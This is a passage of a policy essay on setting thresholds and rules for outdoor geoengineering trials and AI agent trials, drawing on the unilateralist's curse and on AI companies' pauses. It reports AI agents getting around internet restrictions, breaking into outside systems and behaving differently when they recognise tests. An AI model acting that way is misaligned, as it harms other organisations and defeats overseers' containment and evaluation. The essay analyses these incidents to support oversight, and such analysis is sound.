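| Running total | Split releases, a series of small trials | The first trial, unregistered trials | Divide the work among teams and countries |

### How wide the requirement should be

Different triggers can lead to different duties, so finding a single perfect trigger is less urgent. A climate purpose could require a public notice, and exceeding 5 tonnes could require a national permit. Only a significant effect on other countries or an irreversible release would require prior agreement between governments.

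Under such a scheme, SPICE and the Harvard balloon would have needed to register. The 10-tonne flight that Reflective wants would need a national regulator's approval, with notice to other governments. Reflective's 25,000-tonne experiment would be a strong candidate for prior agreement because it would leave a haze over many countries for months, even though its effect on temperature would be too small to detect. A gene drive in wild mosquitoes would also need agreement, most obviously from the governments of countries the insects could reach, while a country on another continent would have a much weaker claim to be asked.

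Supporters of non-use would reject this because it permits the early trials, which they expect to lead to the later ones. There is little evidence so far for that slippery slope. Researchers might object that requiring a national permit for a harmless 10-tonne flight risks delays like those in SPICE. A deadline for the regulator's decision would partly address this concern.

Governments also have to decide how many technologies one rule should cover. Lin would put research on all forms of geoengineering under one system of governance, to help with coordination and public trust, but with closer scrutiny of methods that reflect sunlight. That seems workable if the shared part is limited to a register and common standards of assessment. A threshold set for one method can't be applied to another, because a tonne of sulphur dioxide at 20 km, a tonne of salt at sea level and a tonne of lye in a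 bay have very different effects.

### What could play the part of size for AI?

An AI agent has no weight, so regulators would need another way to measure the size of a trial. They could measure the computing power used to train the model, its abilities, its access to live systems, or the number of copies running.

Suppose a Portuguese software firm wants to test an AI agent that orders spare parts for 30 garages. Each garage would get its own copy for six weeks, which could browse the web, send emails and spend up to €200 per order. The firm rents the underlying model from a large AI company.

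Training compute is the easiest of the four to check in advance, and it is hard to hide because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. European law already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But the Portuguese firm doesn't train any models, so a threshold based on its own training compute would miss the trial. A threshold based on the compute used to train the rented model could catch this trial along with thousands of others, whether the agent buys brake pads or operates a power station. Training compute also stays the same when someone gives an old model new tools. A developer could try to stay below the threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

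Measured capability is a better guide to what could go wrong. If testers find that the rented model can break into computer systems, the firm might need approval even though its agent only buys parts. That is defensible because the agent could still break into systems if the firm's limits on it failed. But the score depends on how hard the testers try. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can test the model with few tools and little time, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Independent testers could deal with weak testing, but only partly with a model that recognises tests.

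One possible trigger is access to live systems, which is a feature of the trial itself. As planned, the agent can write to anyone with an email address, fill in public web forms and spend money. If the firm restricted it to twelve suppliers who had agreed to take part, the trial would hardly need outside approval. A trigger based on access would therefore give developers a reason to design safer trials. The difference is like that between testing chalk in a sealed chamber and releasing it in the open air, except that an agent can look for a way around its restrictions.

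The trigger would have to depend on what the agent can reach, regardless of what the developer believes it can reach. Anthropic thought its test environment was closed, but the connection was open. Before the spare-parts trial began, an outside engineer could try to contact a forbidden address from inside the system. This check would take little time and catch at least the simplest mistakes.

A limit on tasks would track the risk better than a limit on copies, although the number of copies seems like the closest substitute for tonnes. If each of the 30 copies handled 20 orders a day for 42 days, they would complete 25,200 tasks, slightly more than the average number of test runs per break-in that Anthropic found. Ordering brake pads should be far less risky than a hacking exercise without safeguards, so nobody should expect a break-in here, but 30 copies can still do enough work for rare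 failures to appear. The number of copies matters separately if they can communicate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Because anyone can start more copies within minutes, the software that runs the agents would have to enforce either limit.

Access is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether a trial needs permission. Capability can then determine how strict the conditions should be, and the number of tasks can determine how soon someone should review the results. Training compute is better for identifying which companies regulators should watch.

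None of this yet makes the trial a matter for several governments. The agent might email a German supplier on its first day, and if cross-border contact were enough, almost every agent trial would need an international agreement. A workable trigger would have to be much narrower. It could cover agents that can alter other people's systems without consent and that nobody could reliably stop once they were out. An agent that could copy itself onto outside computers would meet both conditions if it were tested with an open connection. For the garages, a spending cap, a short list of suppliers and the ordinary law of Portugal and the EU would probably be enough.

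## Does waiting for agreement give the least cautious actor a veto?

A trigger such as 5 tonnes of sulphur dioxide has no effect until governments accept it, and those least worried about a technology have the least reason to do so. Opponents of prior agreement often conclude that waiting for it gives a veto to the least cautious actor, meaning the state, firm or person most willing to go ahead. Supporters reply that this actor already decides what happens when there is no agreement. The two sides are partly talking about different powers, one to block an agreement and the other to act without one.

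With no rule, anyone able to run a trial can run it, so the least cautious actor decides for everyone. Under a rule that requires unanimous approval, any objector can block a trial, out of caution or to gain an advantage, such as time to catch up. While governments are still negotiating a rule, a country that wants to keep its freedom to act can refuse to join, which blocks the rule if every country must agree to it.

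The effect of refusing to agree depends on whether trials may continue in the meantime. If they may, delay benefits the people who want to run them. If everyone honours a pause until there is an agreement, those who want no trials at all can prolong it by never agreeing. The worst arrangement is a pause that only careful teams honour, because a deadlock then leaves outdoor work to careless teams.

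### Eleven actors who sometimes make mistakes

The danger of letting anyone act alone is known as the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth with sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet. Although all twenty want what is best for the world, their estimates contain honest errors, and the country with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome. The more countries there are, the further that estimate is likely to lie above the truth.

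If eleven actors each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a bad trial for a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 per cent.

Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because a good trial goes ahead only if all eleven recognise that it is good, which happens 31 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. Under majority rule, the group decides wrongly only if at least six of the eleven are wrong about the same trial, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time.

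| Rule | Bad trial goes ahead | Good trial blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may go ahead | 69% | Almost never |
| All eleven must agree | Almost never | 69% |
| A majority decides | 0.03% | 0.03% |

These percentages don't show how serious each mistake is. Wrongly approving the release of a kilogram of chalk would do almost no physical harm, so letting teams decide for themselves is tolerable if physical harm is the main concern. Wrongly approving a self-spreading gene drive could change a species across a continent, and avoiding that might justify blocking many trials. Someone who expects a harmless balloon flight to create political momentum will consider even the chalk release a serious mistake.

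An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what it would mean to be the only one willing to go ahead. In a simple version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half the typical size of an error. With four actors, the threshold rises to the full size of a typical error. A team that is alone in wanting a trial should therefore be more doubtful of its own judgement, even if it can't find a flaw in it.

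Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not obviously support their advice, because dissenters who ignored everyone else have often brought progress. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries were probably too deferential to begin with. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats their concession as the main lesson. The historical objection is strongest for actions that others can later reverse or ignore, so it supports a balloon flight more than a gene drive.

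### Shared errors and unequal stakes

Majority voting does so well in the table because the eleven actors err independently, but real experts read the same papers and often use the same climate models. Suppose a flawed study misleads all eleven 5 per cent of the time, and they otherwise err independently, with each still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. A majority would then approve a bad trial about 5 per cent of the time, roughly 170 times as often as before. The chance that someone wrongly goes ahead alone falls from 69 to 48 per cent, because more mistakes coincide. If the actors always made the same mistakes, all three rules would fail 10 per cent of the time. A second review based on a different model may therefore help more than several extra votes.

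The calculation also assumes that a trial is simply good or bad for the world. The economists Cherry and Kroll point out that countries will probably prefer different temperatures, so the same amount of cooling can help some and harm others. Suppose six countries would each gain one unit of welfare from a cooling programme and five would each lose three. The programme would win a majority vote by six to five but leave the world nine units worse off, even if every country judged its effects correctly.

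A small trial would have almost no direct effect on any country, so governments would mostly vote on what they expected it to lead to. A country that feared drought from a full programme could reasonably oppose a trial that released only a kilogram of chalk. Other governments would struggle to distinguish that objection from the same one made by a country that merely wanted to slow a rival's research.

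### A few grams over Mexico

Make Sunsets shows how little it takes to act alone. In April 2022, months before the company existed, its founder, Luke Iseman, launched two balloons from Mexico's Baja peninsula without seeking any approval. According to *A startup says it’s begun releasing particles into the atmosphere*, the balloons carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide and no monitoring equipment, so it is unclear whether the gas reached the stratosphere. That December, in *Actively Launching*, Iseman (2022) told a mailing list that the company was selling cooling credits and offered to help other people start their own launch programmes.

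Mexico's government announced its ban the following month. The company carried on in the United States, where SRM360's *Make Sunsets* counts more than 160 balloons and 140 kg of sulphur dioxide since February 2023. Mexico could keep the balloons out of only its territory, so the company just had to find another country that would tolerate them.

The releases have done almost nothing to the climate. At Reflective's rate of 0.1°C for each million tonnes a year, 140 kg would cool the planet by about a seventy-millionth of a degree. Cooling it by a tenth of a degree would take more than a billion launches a year with balloons of this size. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, take seriously the possibility that private groups could cool the planet with many small balloons, perhaps with a state's secret support. Larger balloons would need fewer launches, but an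 operation on that scale would be hard to hide and easy for a government that objected to stop.

Very few actors could deploy the technology against the will of others. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, conclude that only the United States and China could, over other countries' objections, carry out a programme that cools the planet by 1°C by mid-century. SRM360's *Unilateral deployment* also finds that few could act alone, because large-scale use needs a fleet of aircraft that can carry heavy loads at high altitude. If two actors each err 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 19 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for eleven actors. A 19 per cent chance is still a large risk for a decision about the whole planet, and more countries might be able to carry out smaller programmes.

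The least cautious actor can therefore run a small trial almost at will, but cannot control the climate that way. Iseman's influence was political, since his release of a few grams of gas prompted Mexico's ban. That ban would also stop university scientists, who had no say in whether he launched.

### What has Stardust released?

Stardust has much more money than Make Sunsets and claims more restraint. The company has raised $75 million since 2023, as Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* describes a team of about 25 that hopes to have particles, aircraft and monitoring equipment ready by the end of the decade. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the company will take part only in government-led deployment.

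Stardust has released something outdoors, but apparently not the particles it wants to sell. SRM360's *Stardust* cites a Politico report on a 2023 investor presentation, which said the company had already run low-altitude outdoor experiments with "test particles." Stardust told SRM360 that these were checks of measurement equipment, using commercially available materials such as the white smoke from air shows, and that it did not consider them outdoor experiments in reflecting sunlight. Yedvab similarly called them "a few outdoor aerial checks" in a statement that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes. The public has only the company's own account of what it released and how much.

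Stardust later planned to test its own particles inside a jet flying at 18 km. The jet would have drawn in air from the stratosphere and, like the CLOUDS balloon, kept the particles enclosed. The tests could have begun in April 2026, but SRM360 cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

The company has since become more open. In spring 2026 it published its own rules for research and several papers identifying its particles as silica and calcium carbonate. David Keith, who supports research on aerosol injection, objects to more than its secrecy. He told Heatmap News that companies tend to overstate benefits and understate risks because they have to sell a product. He also thinks Stardust is almost certainly wrong that its particles would be inert in the stratosphere.

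Yedvab has promised to wait for governments but has not said how many. Stardust has disclosed discussions with American policymakers, and one of its papers concerns coordination among several states. But a contract with the United States alone could arguably count as deployment led by governments, and the United States is one of the two countries that could proceed over everyone else's objections. If one government is enough, the company is leaving the decision to the least cautious government that can afford its product.

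### Why the UN talks failed

Governments have twice tried to discuss the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, which normally decides by consensus. Neither proposal would have regulated any trials.

In 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked for a UN assessment of geoengineering, covering both carbon removal and methods of reflecting sunlight. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, arguing that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should assess the science. The United States also resisted precautionary language, while the European Union and Bolivia wanted it strengthened. Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

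In 2024 Switzerland made a narrower proposal, for an expert group only on reflecting sunlight. This time much of the resistance came from countries that wanted tighter restrictions. African governments, along with Colombia, Mexico and some Pacific island states, feared that a group examining possible benefits would make the technology look legitimate. They wanted the text to restate existing restrictions and refer to a non-use agreement. The United States and Saudi Arabia, among others, reportedly resisted those additions. Negotiators reduced the plan to collecting existing information but still could not agree, so Switzerland again withdrew its proposal.

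The least cautious countries are therefore more responsible for the failure in 2019 than for the one in 2024. In both years, the countries that objected found it acceptable to have no decision. Those that favoured restrictions still had the biodiversity convention's 2010 text, and those that wanted freedom faced no binding rule. A compromise would have required each side to give up something it already had.

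Researchers and funders are no more united. In October 2026, more than 250 researchers, funders and allies met in Reykjavik for a closed-door summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### What Europe could agree on

The governments of the European Union agreed on a common position by leaving trials out of it. On 21 April 2026 their foreign ministers called for a moratorium on deploying methods that reflect sunlight, full application of the precautionary principle and close monitoring of initiatives. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026) give no date or condition for ending the moratorium. Their only statement on research is that the EU will continue to take part in discussions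 about possible international arrangements.

That is more cautious diplomacy than the EU's scientific advisers recommended in 2024. They wanted the EU to "proactively negotiate" a global regime, according to Climate Home News' *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say*.

The Council's statement is a political position with no legal force, and it doesn't commit either of the two countries that could deploy alone. But it shows that 27 governments can agree on deployment when they don't have to settle what counts as a small trial. If those governments keep to their position, it could also reduce Stardust's potential customers by 27. *From moratorium to mandate*, a comment from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that the company plans to sell patented technology to governments and warns that a market is forming.

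### AI companies that paused alone

AI developers have faced a similar choice between acting alone and waiting for their rivals. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

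If one company stops and the others continue, a less careful rival may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But a company that continues for this reason lets its closest rival set its pace. If several companies reason this way, they may all continue even though each would prefer that they all stopped.

Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work without waiting for others to agree. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskiest training environments for several weeks.

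In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause covered work in which an agent can reach the real world, so OpenAI in effect suspended its own trials. Reuters reported that the company also shelved a public model release planned for October.

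These pauses do not contradict the change Anthropic made in February. Both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so they had legal and commercial reasons to fix the problem whatever their rivals did. Each decided for itself when to restart. The completed pauses lasted weeks and partly overlapped, which limited what either company could lose to the other. The pauses show that a company will stop briefly to repair its own tests, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it.

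In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators, a step that puts the company at little disadvantage if nobody follows. Slowing development could put it at a serious disadvantage, and for that he called for coordination across the industry and between governments. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The White House accord later that month did not set a common pace.

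Amodei's offer on evaluators at least led OpenAI to make a similar commitment. Coordinating the pace would be harder, even with goodwill, because competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Governments would have to permit such an agreement or impose one.

### Commitments that take effect together

A promise can be conditional on what others do. For example, five AI companies could each sign a pledge to keep hacking tests off the open internet, which would take effect only once all five had signed. No company would be bound alone, so one that feared falling behind the others could sign safely. This solves the problem if the companies mainly worry about being the only one bound, but not if one of them would rather stay out and profit from the others' restraint.

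Whether one country can block an agreement depends largely on how many countries must join and which ones. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, was to take effect once at least eleven members had joined that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the main chemicals. This threshold brought in the largest consumers without letting any small country hold up the rest, and the treaty was in force by 1989. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests instead requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of them have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, and any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect.

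The London Protocol's 2013 amendment has a milder version of this problem, since two-thirds of the parties must accept it before it takes effect, whether or not they have any interest in trials at sea. For large stratospheric experiments, it might be better to require acceptance by the countries that host most of the research and could launch the aircraft. The rule would take effect sooner, though it still wouldn't cover a company that moved to a country outside the group.

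An agreement among AI companies would also need someone to check that all the signatories were keeping to it. Evaluators working inside the companies could do this if their contracts let them share their findings with the other signatories.

### Fewer countries or more votes

Horton and colleagues think that whether large-scale cooling happens will depend largely on how far the United States and China agree. They compare this with Cold War disputes over Antarctica, nuclear tests in the atmosphere and experiments in space. The comparison offers some encouragement, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned their own atmospheric tests in 1963 without waiting for everyone. But France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

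Space provides a closer parallel to a small trial. In 1963 the US military put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to test a form of radio communication, despite protests from astronomers in other countries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to consult other governments before an experiment that could harmfully interfere with those governments' space activities, but it doesn't give them a veto. A few powerful states could accept a similar duty for stratospheric trials fairly easily, because it would delay their trials but leave the final decision to them.

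Powerful countries can agree quickly partly because they leave out most of the people affected. Two governments that could each cool the planet might also find it convenient to agree to do it together. African countries that worry about the monsoon would have little reason to trust a pact between the United States and China unless they had a formal role in it.

Majority voting would include them, and it performs best in the simple model. The UN Environment Assembly's rules already allow majority decisions, although governments avoid them. But a country can usually ignore a vote it has lost. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7. Norway used its right to object and later resumed whaling, and Japan eventually left the commission. The vote still greatly reduced whaling, which suggests that a majority rule can be useful even when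 it doesn't bind everyone.

Governments would also have to agree on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act would favour optimists, since some countries may not have developed the capability because they thought the idea was bad. A vote among everyone affected is fairer but much harder to organise. They also ask whether a country that intends to ignore an unfavourable result should have a vote. That concern is a good reason to make accepting the result a condition of taking part.

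### Deadlines and closed markets

A deadline limits what an objector can achieve by doing nothing. Under the EU's AI Act, silence for 30 days usually counts as approval of a trial. Governments could adopt a similar rule among themselves, letting a trial go ahead after 60 days unless a majority of them objected.

Voting can fail to protect against bad trials if silence counts as consent. Suppose that five of the eleven actors in the earlier example never read the file. Blocking a bad trial takes six objections, so all six remaining actors must recognise it as bad. At least one of them fails to do so 47 per cent of the time, and the trial goes ahead. If a trial instead needs more than half of the votes actually cast, the chance that a bad one goes ahead falls to about 0.1 per cent. Those who reply by a deadline should therefore decide, but silence should count as refusal for anything that can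 spread or that nobody could undo.

A determined holdout may also find another stage of the process to block. Since 1995, World Trade Organization rulings on trade disputes have taken effect unless every member agrees to reject them, so the losing country cannot stop them alone. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019. A losing country could then stall a ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

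Cutting off a holdout's money or customers works without its consent. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a strong reason to join. It also helped that American companies such as DuPont stood to gain from selling substitutes, as Heatmap News notes. A company reluctant to give up methods of reflecting sunlight has no equivalent product to sell instead.

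This remedy would suit Stardust particularly well because its only intended customers are governments. If governments jointly promised not to buy from any company that had run unapproved trials, Stardust would have a reason to seek approval. The promise would have to include the United States to have much effect. For Make Sunsets, governments could forbid the sale of cooling credits, much as the London rules discouraged carbon offsets from iron fertilisation.

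The EU could use its market in the same way for AI, by requiring developers to show how they had contained their tests, wherever they ran them, before selling a model in Europe. An American company that wanted European customers would then have to meet the standard even if the US never adopted it, but a developer that sold nothing in Europe could ignore it.

States need stronger deterrents than companies do, since a government that pays for its own programme needs neither investors nor customers. SRM360 suggests that countries could announce in advance how they would jointly respond to a rogue deployment. Some researchers have gone further and considered releasing substances that would cancel the cooling. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* cites work suggesting that this threat would make a lone deployment less likely, but at the risk of "dangerous brinkmanship". None of these threats would be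 credible against a balloon carrying a kilogram of chalk, because no government would impose serious sanctions over a trial whose effect on the climate it could not detect.
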